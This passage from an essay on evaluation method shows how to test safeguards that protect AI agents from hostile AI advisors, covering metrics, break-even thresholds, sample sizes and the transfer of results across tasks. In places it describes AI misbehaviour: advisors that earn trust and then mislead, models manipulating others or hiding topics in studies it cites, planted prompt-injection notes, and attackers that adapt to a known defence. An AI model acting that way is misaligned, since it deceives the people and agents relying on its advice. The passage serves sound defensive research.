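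The mixed condition matters most for safeguards that carry information from one decision to the next. If a safeguard treats every decision separately, its result in a mixture is the weighted average of its results under honest and hostile advice. With 20% hostile advisors, for example, agents using the harness would solve about 72.5% of problems (0.8 × 73.9 + 0.2 × 66.9). If they solved far fewer in a real mixture, that would suggest an advisor was using trust it had earned earlier. Some advisors in this condition should therefore switch from honest to hostile during the task.

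The comparison also needs an agent that has no safeguard but gets the same number of extra model calls as the safeguarded agent, to use as it likes. Otherwise, evaluators might credit the safeguard with an improvement that came only from the extra calls.

### Why the gains may not add up

Two safeguards that each work alone may add little when combined. In the example of services A and B, trying each service ten times and keeping the better one cuts the expected loss under a hostile advisor from 5.0 successes to 2.2.

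Now suppose that the agent has only the premature-commitment flag from the same example, which goes off if it neglects a service that it has tried fewer than five times. The agent sends ten jobs to B, the flag goes off, and the agent has to give A five jobs. If it then keeps the service with the higher success rate, and the advisor breaks ties, it chooses B 42% of the time. The expected loss is

10 × 0.1 + 35 × 0.1 × 0.42 ≈ 2.5,

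so the flag alone saves about 2.5 successes.

Adding the two savings gives 5.3, more than the agent had to lose. Together, the safeguards actually save 2.8, the same as the exploration minimum alone. If the agent alternates between A and B during its trials, it has tried both ten times by the end, and the flag never goes off. The experiment can measure this overlap as

Interaction = saving from both − saving from the first alone − saving from the second alone.

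Here the interaction is about −2.5. The overlap does no harm if the agent uses what it learned from the trials. But if the agent completes them and then goes back to obeying the advisor, it loses 4.0 successes without triggering an alert, because the forced trials have already met the flag's evidence requirement.

Other pairs of safeguards might work better together. An agent could consult a second, independent advisor and make forced trials only when the two advisors disagree, which would preserve more of the benefit of honest advice. Adding a standing warning could undo some of that gain if it made the agent distrust the second advisor as well.

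### Measuring protection and its costs

Let N be the agent's success rate with no advice, H its rate with hostile advice and T its rate with honest advice. H′ and T′ are the rates with the safeguard on. Then

Harm recovered = (H′ − H) / (N − H)

Benefit retained = (T′ − N) / (T − N).

For the harness, these come to 36.4 / 40.6, or 90%, and 2.7 / 19.9, or 14%.

The percentages are unreliable when advice makes little difference. Honest advice raised Claude Opus 4.8's average solve rate by only 3.3 points. With the harness, the model scored 1.7 points below its unadvised baseline, so its benefit retained was about −50%. One or two different answers could have changed that figure greatly, so researchers should also report the difference in percentage points.

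Harm recovered can also overstate a safeguard's protection. In the ECLoop example, the formula gives 11.8 / 20, or 59%, although the program did nothing to counter the advisor. The remaining harm, the gap between the protected agent's results with no advice and with hostile advice, would still be 20 points.

A safeguard can have drawbacks that the solve rate does not measure. One is the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honestly advised decisions in which the safeguard goes off or blocks the advice. Another is the number of extra model calls. Robinson and colleagues found that the harness consistently produced more output than the warning did.

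Delay can make a safeguard reject good advice. In *Securing quantum error correction against misleading advice from AI agents*, Özgüler (2026) simulated an AI adviser that recommends changes to how a quantum computer corrects its errors. An attacker could mislead the adviser by planting a note for it to read. A separate program accepted a change only if recent measurements showed it would help, after allowing for possible changes in the noise since then.

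The AI model's response time counted towards the age of the measurements. In the main scenario, with Özgüler's most general safety limit, each second added 0.0108 to the estimated worst-case risk. The best correction could lower that risk by about 0.13. After roughly 12 seconds, the program would therefore have rejected even the best correction, however precise the original measurements were.

*Trust No Tool* (2026), which tests defences against malicious tools, combines safety and usefulness in one score:

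Score = (B + A) / 2 − 1.5 × (1 − B) − (1 − A),

where B is the share of malicious actions that the defence blocks and A is the share of normal actions that it accepts. Negative scores become zero. A defence that rejects everything scores zero, as does one that accepts everything, while one that handles 90% of both kinds correctly scores 0.65. The weight of 1.5 is an assumption about the cost of accepting a malicious action, and another developer might reasonably choose a different number. The separate rates are more useful because readers can apply their own weights.

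### Why more exploration or more refusals proves little

An agent that explores more can still make worse choices. With a hostile advisor, an agent that tries each of the two services ten times and then obeys the advice loses 4.0 successes, while one that tries each service once and stays with the one that has the better record loses 3.5.

A higher rejection rate is also poor evidence that a safeguard works, because an agent can reject more recommendations without judging any of them. Suppose an agent ignores half of all recommendations at random and performs on those decisions as well as it does alone. It avoids half the harm from hostile advice and keeps half the benefit of honest advice. If it ignores 80% instead, it avoids 80% of the harm and keeps 20% of the benefit. Whatever share it ignores, the two percentages add up to 100%.

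A safeguard that can distinguish good advice from bad should therefore score more than 100% in total, provided it doesn't also improve the agent's unadvised work. The harness scored just over 100%, and the standing warning scored about 67%. Ignoring 45% of recommendations at random would have prevented as much harm as the warning did, while keeping 55% of the benefit instead of 22%.

### How many advisors must be hostile

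A safeguard that has a cost under honest advice is worth using only if enough advisors are hostile. Let h be the share of hostile advisors, G the number of points that the safeguard gains under hostile advice, and C the number that it loses under honest advice. If a harmful decision costs k times as much as a missed benefit, the average gain is

h × k × G − (1 − h) × C.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even share:

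h = C / (C + kG).

The table applies the formula to the results from Robinson and colleagues. It compares each policy with taking all advice.

| Policy | Gain under hostile advice | Loss under honest advice | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, harm costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance harness | 36.4 points | 17.2 points | 32% | 4.5% |
| Standing warning | 18.1 points | 15.6 points | 46% | 7.9% |
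| Ignore all advice | 40.6 points | 19.9 points | 33% | 4.7% |

If a harmful decision is as bad as a missed benefit, the harness breaks even when 17.2 / 53.6, or about 32%, of advisors are hostile. Few developers would knowingly use advisors if that many were hostile. If a harmful decision is ten times as bad as a missed benefit, the threshold falls to about 4.5%.

The last row shows why a safeguard should be compared with having no advisor at all. When harm is weighted ten times as heavily, the harness beats ignoring all advice only if fewer than about 6% of advisors are hostile. It is the best of the three policies only when between about 4.5% and 6% are hostile. Changing the weight given to harm moves this range but never makes the warning the best choice, because the warning's two percentages add up to less than 100%.

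The safeguard's running costs raise the break-even share. If the harness's extra queries are as costly as a two-percentage-point drop in the solve rate, its break-even share with equal costs rises from 32% to 36%.

### How many decisions the experiment needs

Suppose that a safeguard raises the solve rate under hostile advice from 30% to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed in each condition is approximately

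n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353.

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. The second bracket adds the variance of a single result in each of the two conditions, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations of language models, includes this kind of calculation.

The harm a safeguard does may be harder to detect than the protection it gives, because the harm is often smaller. Detecting a drop from 91% to 86% under honest advice would take about 635 decisions per condition. Detecting a ten-point interaction between two safeguards takes roughly twice as many decisions per condition as detecting a ten-point difference between two conditions, because the estimate combines the random errors of four conditions instead of two.

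Running ten tasks 35 times each gives 350 results, but far less information than 350 different tasks. An agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction for repeated measurements:

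Design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of runs per task. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent results.

If the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%, the correlation between results on the same task (ρ) is 1/3. With ten tasks and 35 runs each, the design effect is 12.3, so the 350 results are equivalent to about 28 independent ones. With four tasks and 88 runs each, the 352 results are equivalent to about 12. Adding more runs per task cannot raise the equivalent number of independent results above 30 for ten tasks or 12 for four.

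Testing the agent with and without the safeguard on the same tasks helps, because hard tasks then lower both results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that such a comparison can reliably detect. With the same 80% chance and 5% significance level, it is

2.8 × √((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n),

where n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs per task in each condition. The two σ² terms measure how much results vary when the agent repeats a task, and ω² measures how much the safeguard's true effect varies from task to task. More runs reduce the σ² terms but leave ω² unchanged.

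Suppose task difficulty is spread evenly, as before, and the success rates with and without the safeguard have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks. Then ω² is 1/12. Even with unlimited runs, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is about 26 percentage points with ten tasks and about 40 with four. The formula is only approximate for so few tasks, and the true minimums are probably larger.

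Miller uses 1/9 for ω² in his example and calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions. But the correlation he assumes gives 1/12, which reduces the number to about 730. Either way, a test of a small effect needs hundreds of separate questions. Miller also reports that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, rose from 0.44 to 1.34 once he accounted for questions sharing a passage.

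Robinson and colleagues appear to have counted repeated attempts at the same problem as separate results when they compared the harness with the warning. Their test has 314 degrees of freedom, which reflects how many separate results it used, but 24 problems and six models provide only 288 results across the two defences if each model attempts each problem once. The large gains from the harness may well be real, but the test makes them look more certain than they are. The usual correction for repeated attempts would not fully solve the problem, because it needs about 50 separate groups, according to *GYROval*.

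When agents influence one another, the whole run should count as one result. The original analysis in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) counted each of the eight agents in a run separately, although they had talked to one another. Three runs at temperature zero also produced identical responses, so they amounted to one result. Similarly, 50 jobs divided between A and B form a single run because each choice depends on earlier results.

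If the agent attempts 353 tasks under all 32 conditions, the experiment requires about 11,300 attempts. If none of the seven safeguard combinations had any effect, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 30%. To reduce this risk, *evalci* can apply Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers make many comparisons.

### Why one kind of task is not enough

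Several hundred shopping decisions would still be weak evidence of how a safeguard performs in code reviews. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, the study of biased committee members by Zaman and colleagues, covers 13,590 scenarios in six simulated environments. In the first five, AI models bargained, debated, contributed to a common pool, sold products or rated candidates. In each environment, the researchers ranked six models by how much they manipulated others when their instructions allowed it.

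The models' manipulation rankings were almost unrelated from one environment to another. The average correlation across the ten pairs of environments was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Four of the correlations were negative, and the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. A test of a safeguard that uses one advisor on one task may therefore involve a model that manipulates little in that setting.

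With only six models, the individual correlations are imprecise. Two unrelated rankings of six models would show a correlation of at least 0.6, positive or negative, roughly a quarter of the time. The results are good evidence against a strong, consistent ranking, but they do not rule out a weak one.

The standing warning recovered 61% of the harm in online commerce but only 3% in code merging, which is some evidence that safeguards fail to carry over between tasks. Zaman and colleagues' study cannot show this, because they measured manipulators, not defences.

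The study also illustrates why thousands of scenarios can't replace different kinds of task. In some environments models misrepresented facts, and in others they misrepresented what they would do or took manipulative actions. The researchers concluded that task difficulty mattered more in the first group, and instructions and incentives in the second. But when they accounted for the small number of environments, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.106), although the paper describes it as surviving the test.

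They then tested the idea on a new task, sorting email under a hidden instruction to suppress certain topics, and registered their predictions beforehand. They predicted that instructions would affect manipulation at least twice as much as task difficulty, and the measured effect was 6.1 times as large. They also predicted almost no suppression when the instructions forbade it, but Llama 3.3 70B had a suppression rate of 0.198, far above their limit of 0.05. Because they had already registered that limit, they couldn't change it to fit the result.

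Researchers testing a safeguard should likewise fix the number of forced trials, the threshold for the flag, the wording of any warning, and the results that would count as success or failure before the main experiment. They should choose these settings on one group of tasks and test them on another. The harness experiment, by contrast, estimated each agent's skill from its performance on the test tasks themselves.

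Zaman and colleagues also reran parts of two environments with differently worded instructions, and the main pattern held. Researchers could test warnings the same way, since a result might depend on one particular sentence.

### Advisors that know the safeguard

An advisor is usually easier to stop if it doesn't take the safeguard into account. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues this about attacks hidden in material that an AI model reads. A capable attacker who knows the defence will look for its weaknesses, so tests with fixed attacks can overestimate its protection.

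The share of harm a safeguard recovers on average across attacks can never be lower than the share it recovers in the worst case. Suppose a hostile advisor has three ways to mislead the agent, all equally harmful without the safeguard, and the safeguard recovers 90% of the harm from the first, 80% from the second and 10% from the third. In a test that uses all three equally often, the safeguard recovers 60% of the harm. An advisor that learns which one still works can use it every time, and the safeguard then recovers only 10%.

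In a fair test, the hostile advisor should receive a full description of the safeguard and a set number of practice attempts on tasks outside the final test. That number should be the same for every safeguard, since one could otherwise look stronger only because the advisor had less practice against it. Even then, a good result shows only that this advisor, with this much practice, failed to get past the safeguard.

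The honest advisor should know about the safeguard too. If it knows that the agent must see evidence about both services, it can point to that evidence from the start. Telling only the hostile advisor might exaggerate the safeguard's drawbacks.

The experiment should also deliberately break the safeguard's assumptions. When Özgüler let the noise change faster than the program assumed, the program accepted harmful changes. For an exploration minimum, the equivalent would be to alter a few recorded results and see how many alterations it takes before the agent settles on B.
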